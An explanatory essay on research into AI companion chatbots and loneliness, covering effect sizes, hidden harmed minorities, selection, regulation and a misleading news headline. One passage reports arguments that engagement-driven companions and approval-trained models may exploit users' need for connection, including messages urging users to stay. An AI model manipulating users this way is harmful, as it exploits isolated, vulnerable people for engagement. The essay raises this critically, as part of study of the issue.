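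According to Harvard, De Freitas argues that attachment theory is the right framework for bonds with AI companions, whereas Treuer and Incze propose a behavioural addiction framework. The attachment account seems a better starting point for ordinary users, because it allows for bonds that do people good. But it doesn't establish that a particular bond is harmless, since attachment to another person can also be happy or miserable.

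*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, suggests a more useful threshold for concern. A bond with an AI can support someone's life, but it becomes concerning when the person repeatedly struggles to adapt to changes in the bond, with serious consequences. The editorial calls this "AI attachment dysregulation" and presents it as a hypothesis rather than an established syndrome. To support this hypothesis, researchers would have to show that difficulty adapting predicts lasting distress or disruption to daily life better than general dependence on AI does.

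The editorial also describes the AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. Its 15 items cover emotional closeness, respect or moral concern for the AI, and use of the AI in place of human contact. Only the last comes close to a harm, and even then it matters whether the person already had people to talk to.

### How large an effect must be to matter

Suppose a panel study finds that when people use a chatbot more than usual, they are lonelier at the next wave, with a standardised within-person effect of 0.10. One standard deviation of within-person change is 25 minutes a day for use and 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 for loneliness. An extra 25 minutes a day therefore predicts 0.6 points more loneliness (0.10 × 6).

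Whether 0.6 points matters is a separate question, and researchers should decide how large an effect would matter before they see the result. One method is to ask participants at each wave whether they feel lonelier than last time. If the scores of people who answer "a little lonelier" have risen by 3 points on average, 3 points is a reasonable choice for the smallest effect that matters to an individual. The estimated effect is a fifth of that. Someone would have to use the chatbot for 125 more minutes a day to reach 3 points, assuming each extra minute has the same effect.

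With that threshold, a confidence interval tells readers much more than a p-value.

| 95% interval for the effect, in points | Statistically significant? | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1.1 | Yes | Some average effect, but too small for a person to notice |
| −1 to 1 | No | No average effect large enough to matter |
| −2 to 6 | No | The study cannot tell |

Both of the last two rows would be reported as "we found no significant effect", but only the −1 to 1 interval is evidence that the average effect is negligible. A real example is the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI for 14 days. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they scored 0.065 standard deviations higher than the control group on a measure of broader psychological well-being (p = 0.32), which implies an interval from about −0.06 to 0.19. The data are compatible with no benefit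 and with a benefit nearly twice the size of the 0.10 reduction in loneliness during the trial. A benefit of 0.3, the size the researchers had planned for, is unlikely, but smaller ones remain possible.

The right threshold also depends on who is deciding. Few students would have noticed the average effect of Facebook's arrival in themselves, but Braghieri and colleagues equated it with depression in 2 more students out of every 100, which would be 200,000 people in a population of 10 million. A health ministry should take that effect seriously, even though a student choosing whether to join could reasonably ignore it.

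### How an average can hide a harmed minority

Take 1,000 users of a companion app. It makes 50 of them 8 points lonelier and the other 950 less lonely by 0.4 points each. The average effect is

(50 × 8 − 950 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.02 points.

Even a huge trial would find almost no difference in average loneliness. The spread of scores would hardly help reveal these effects, because if the standard deviation is normally 20 points, they would raise it only to about 20.1. A headline that the app "does not affect loneliness" would be accurate about the average, even though the app affected all 1,000 people.

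Researchers can find such a minority more easily if they can say in advance who belongs to it. If the 50 are people with no close friends, a trial could recruit only such people and randomise them. It would need about 100 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect. Since they make up 5% of users, the team would have to screen about 4,000 users to find 200. Searching dozens of subgroups after an ordinary trial is a poor substitute, because some will show harm by chance.

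An overall benefit can also hide a minority who do worse. In the deactivation experiment, 41.5% of the written answers from people who gave up AI for two weeks described better social interactions, but 8.8% described worse or mixed ones. Those answers have no control group, so some people may have had a bad fortnight for other reasons. They are still a reason to check who does worse without AI before recommending that everyone give it up.

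### Whether small effects add up or fade

The same weekly effect can lead to very different results, depending on how much of it lasts. People who worry about small effects point out that someone may talk to a companion every day for years, so the effects could add up. Others reply that most influences on mood wear off as users adapt.

Suppose each week of heavy use adds 0.05 points of loneliness on the 100-point scale.

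| Share of the increase that lasts from one week to the next | Total after two weeks | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0.1 |

The totals are too similar after two weeks for any realistic trial to tell them apart, but after a year the largest is 26 times the smallest and close to the 3 points that people would notice. Multiplying a two-week effect by 26 to get a yearly one would be right only if the whole effect lasted.

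Research on the early internet provides some evidence that harm can fade. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), Robert Kraut and colleagues reported in 1998 that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. When they followed up with the same households, most of the negative effect had gone. Following the same households makes it less likely that the average improved because harmed users had dropped out, but the internet itself may have changed in the meantime, so fading is not the only explanation.

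On the other hand, two weeks after the deactivation experiment ended, participants reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives (0.18 standard deviations for each). Neither difference had been significant at the end of the experiment. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some effects take longer to develop, which is possible, but fewer people answered the later survey.

Neither result settles the question for AI companionship. A plausible guess is that direct effects on mood fade while effects on friendships accumulate, because when someone stops calling a friend, the friend may eventually stop calling too. To test this, researchers could measure mood and contact with friends separately for a year, then see how quickly each recovers when people cut down on AI companionship.

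### Why selection does not clear a product

Evidence that heavy users were already lonelier does not show that a product is harmless, though companies might argue that it does. Selection may explain some or all of the gap between users and others, but the product could still make its users worse off. The people it harmed would then tend to be those who were lonelier to begin with.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 adults are socially isolated. Of these, 30% become heavy users of a companion app, compared with 5% of the other 800, and heavy use makes users in both groups 2 points lonelier.

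| Group | People | Heavy users | Average rise in loneliness across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 200 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Not isolated | 800 | 40 | 0.1 |

Isolated people are a fifth of the population but bear 60% of the harm, even though the app affects every heavy user equally. A two-point rise in loneliness may also matter more to someone who is already very lonely than to someone with plenty of company.

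*How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, Nature Human Behaviour, September 2026) adds that the effects themselves may be unequal. According to SmarterArticles, the three Singapore researchers describe a "rich-get-richer" process. People with strong families and friendships use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation. People who are isolated or have little access to mental health care are more likely to use them as a substitute. They then get less practice with other people and may gradually lose social skills, which makes human company even harder to find.

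The paper proposes a framework based on existing research rather than reporting a new trial, and it does not claim to settle cause and effect. The idea goes back to another of Kraut's studies, from 2002, which found that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. SmarterArticles also cites two surveys as evidence for the argument. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness, and the Character.AI survey found a link between small social networks and companionship use.

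The chatbot surveys and Folk and Dunn's year-long panel make it fairly clear that isolated people turn to chatbots more, but there is much less evidence that chatbots harm them more than other people. Stanford University (2026) wrote of the Character.AI survey that users with small offline networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support". A one-off survey cannot show that the loneliness came afterwards, and in this one the link between chatbot use and well-being was much the same whatever the size of people's networks. Hu's results for students with strong and weak human support fit the claim of greater harm better, but they are too unstable to be strong evidence.

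Companies may also cause some of the selection. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, argues that companion apps depend on engagement, so the people most likely to become attached or over-reliant are ideal customers. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) argue that developers typically train models to win approval in short conversations, and that models may thereby learn to exploit people's need for connection. These arguments about incentives are not evidence that a given product harms anyone, but they are a good reason to ask companies for data on heavy users, including whether isolated people receive more prompts to return.

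### What restrictions could take away

If heavy use instead made everyone 2 points less lonely, isolated people would receive 60% of the benefit and lose the most from a strict limit on use. A regulator therefore can't decide whether to restrict companions just from knowing that isolated people use them more. The decision depends on whether companions help or harm isolated people, compared with what those people would otherwise have.

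For some users, the alternative to an AI companion may be very poor. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments, found that the most thoughtful defenders of AI companionship often described relationships they could not safely leave, a lifetime of exclusion as neurodivergent people, or isolation after migrating. The study could not verify these accounts, and people who defend companions in public are not typical users. In the survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without being asked that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Without a comparison group, we can't know how many would have recovered anyway, but a regulator who dismissed all 30 would be taking a serious risk.

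Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, reports on a Stanford workshop whose participants disagreed about where protecting adults becomes paternalism. The workshop's report lists support for people who lack other options as a possible benefit, and treats the overall effect as an open question. Anthropic co-organised the workshop, and people from OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI attended, so companies with a commercial interest took part. But independent evidence also leaves the overall effect open.

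Some measures would reduce the risk of harm without taking companions away. The inequality paper recommends limits on emotionally manipulative features, procedures for users in crisis and more support for human connection. Companies could test many such changes by randomly assigning which users get a feature, such as messages that urge them to stay, while everyone keeps their companion. If isolated users did better without the messages, there would be a strong case for removing the feature. Bans and tight daily limits need better evidence, because they impose a known loss on users to prevent a harm that researchers have not yet established.

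### A headline about ChatGPT and loneliness

In March 2025, Fortune covered the MIT and OpenAI research under the headline *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely* (Nolan, 2025). The text of the article says only that frequent use "may be linked to" loneliness, and it quotes the researchers' abstract, in which higher daily use "correlated with" loneliness. The headline goes beyond the text in three ways.

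| Words in the headline | What the trial can support |
|---|---|
| "might be making" | Participants chose how long to talk beyond five minutes a day, so loneliness may have led to use |
| "its most frequent users" | The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for less than 28 |
| "more lonely" | People who used it longer ended up lonelier than similar people who used it less, while average loneliness fell slightly |

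Even with the word "might", the headline suggests a direction of cause that the data do not favour. "Lonelier people might be using ChatGPT more" would fit the same correlation. Average loneliness also fell, so even the people who used ChatGPT most may have ended less lonely than they started.

The article uses causal language for a comparison that the researchers did not randomise, but reports that personal conversations "were correlated with" loneliness. A causal verb would have been easier to defend for personal conversations because the researchers had randomly assigned some people personal topics, though the revised paper later reported no significant effect.

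The strongest claim the four-week trial supports is that adults who chose to use ChatGPT for longer ended up slightly lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely. A causal headline such as "Two weeks without AI made ChatGPT users slightly less lonely on average" would be reasonable for the deactivation experiment, because the participants who gave up AI were chosen at random.

### A checklist for new studies

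- What exactly did the study compare, and which of the four claims about harm does the headline make?
- How did the researchers define heavy use, and did they use logs or people's own estimates?
- Who or what decided how much each person used the chatbot? If people decided for themselves, what else could have affected both their use and the outcome?
- Did the researchers measure harm, or only use, attachment or reliance?
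- Who could not appear in the data because they had quit, dropped out or never joined?
- How large is the effect in scale points, and who would notice a change of that size?
- If the effect was not significant, does the confidence interval rule out a harm that matters?
- Did the study include enough isolated or otherwise vulnerable people to show whether they fared differently?
- How long did the study last, and did anyone check whether the effect grew or faded afterwards?
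- What would these people have done without the chatbot?
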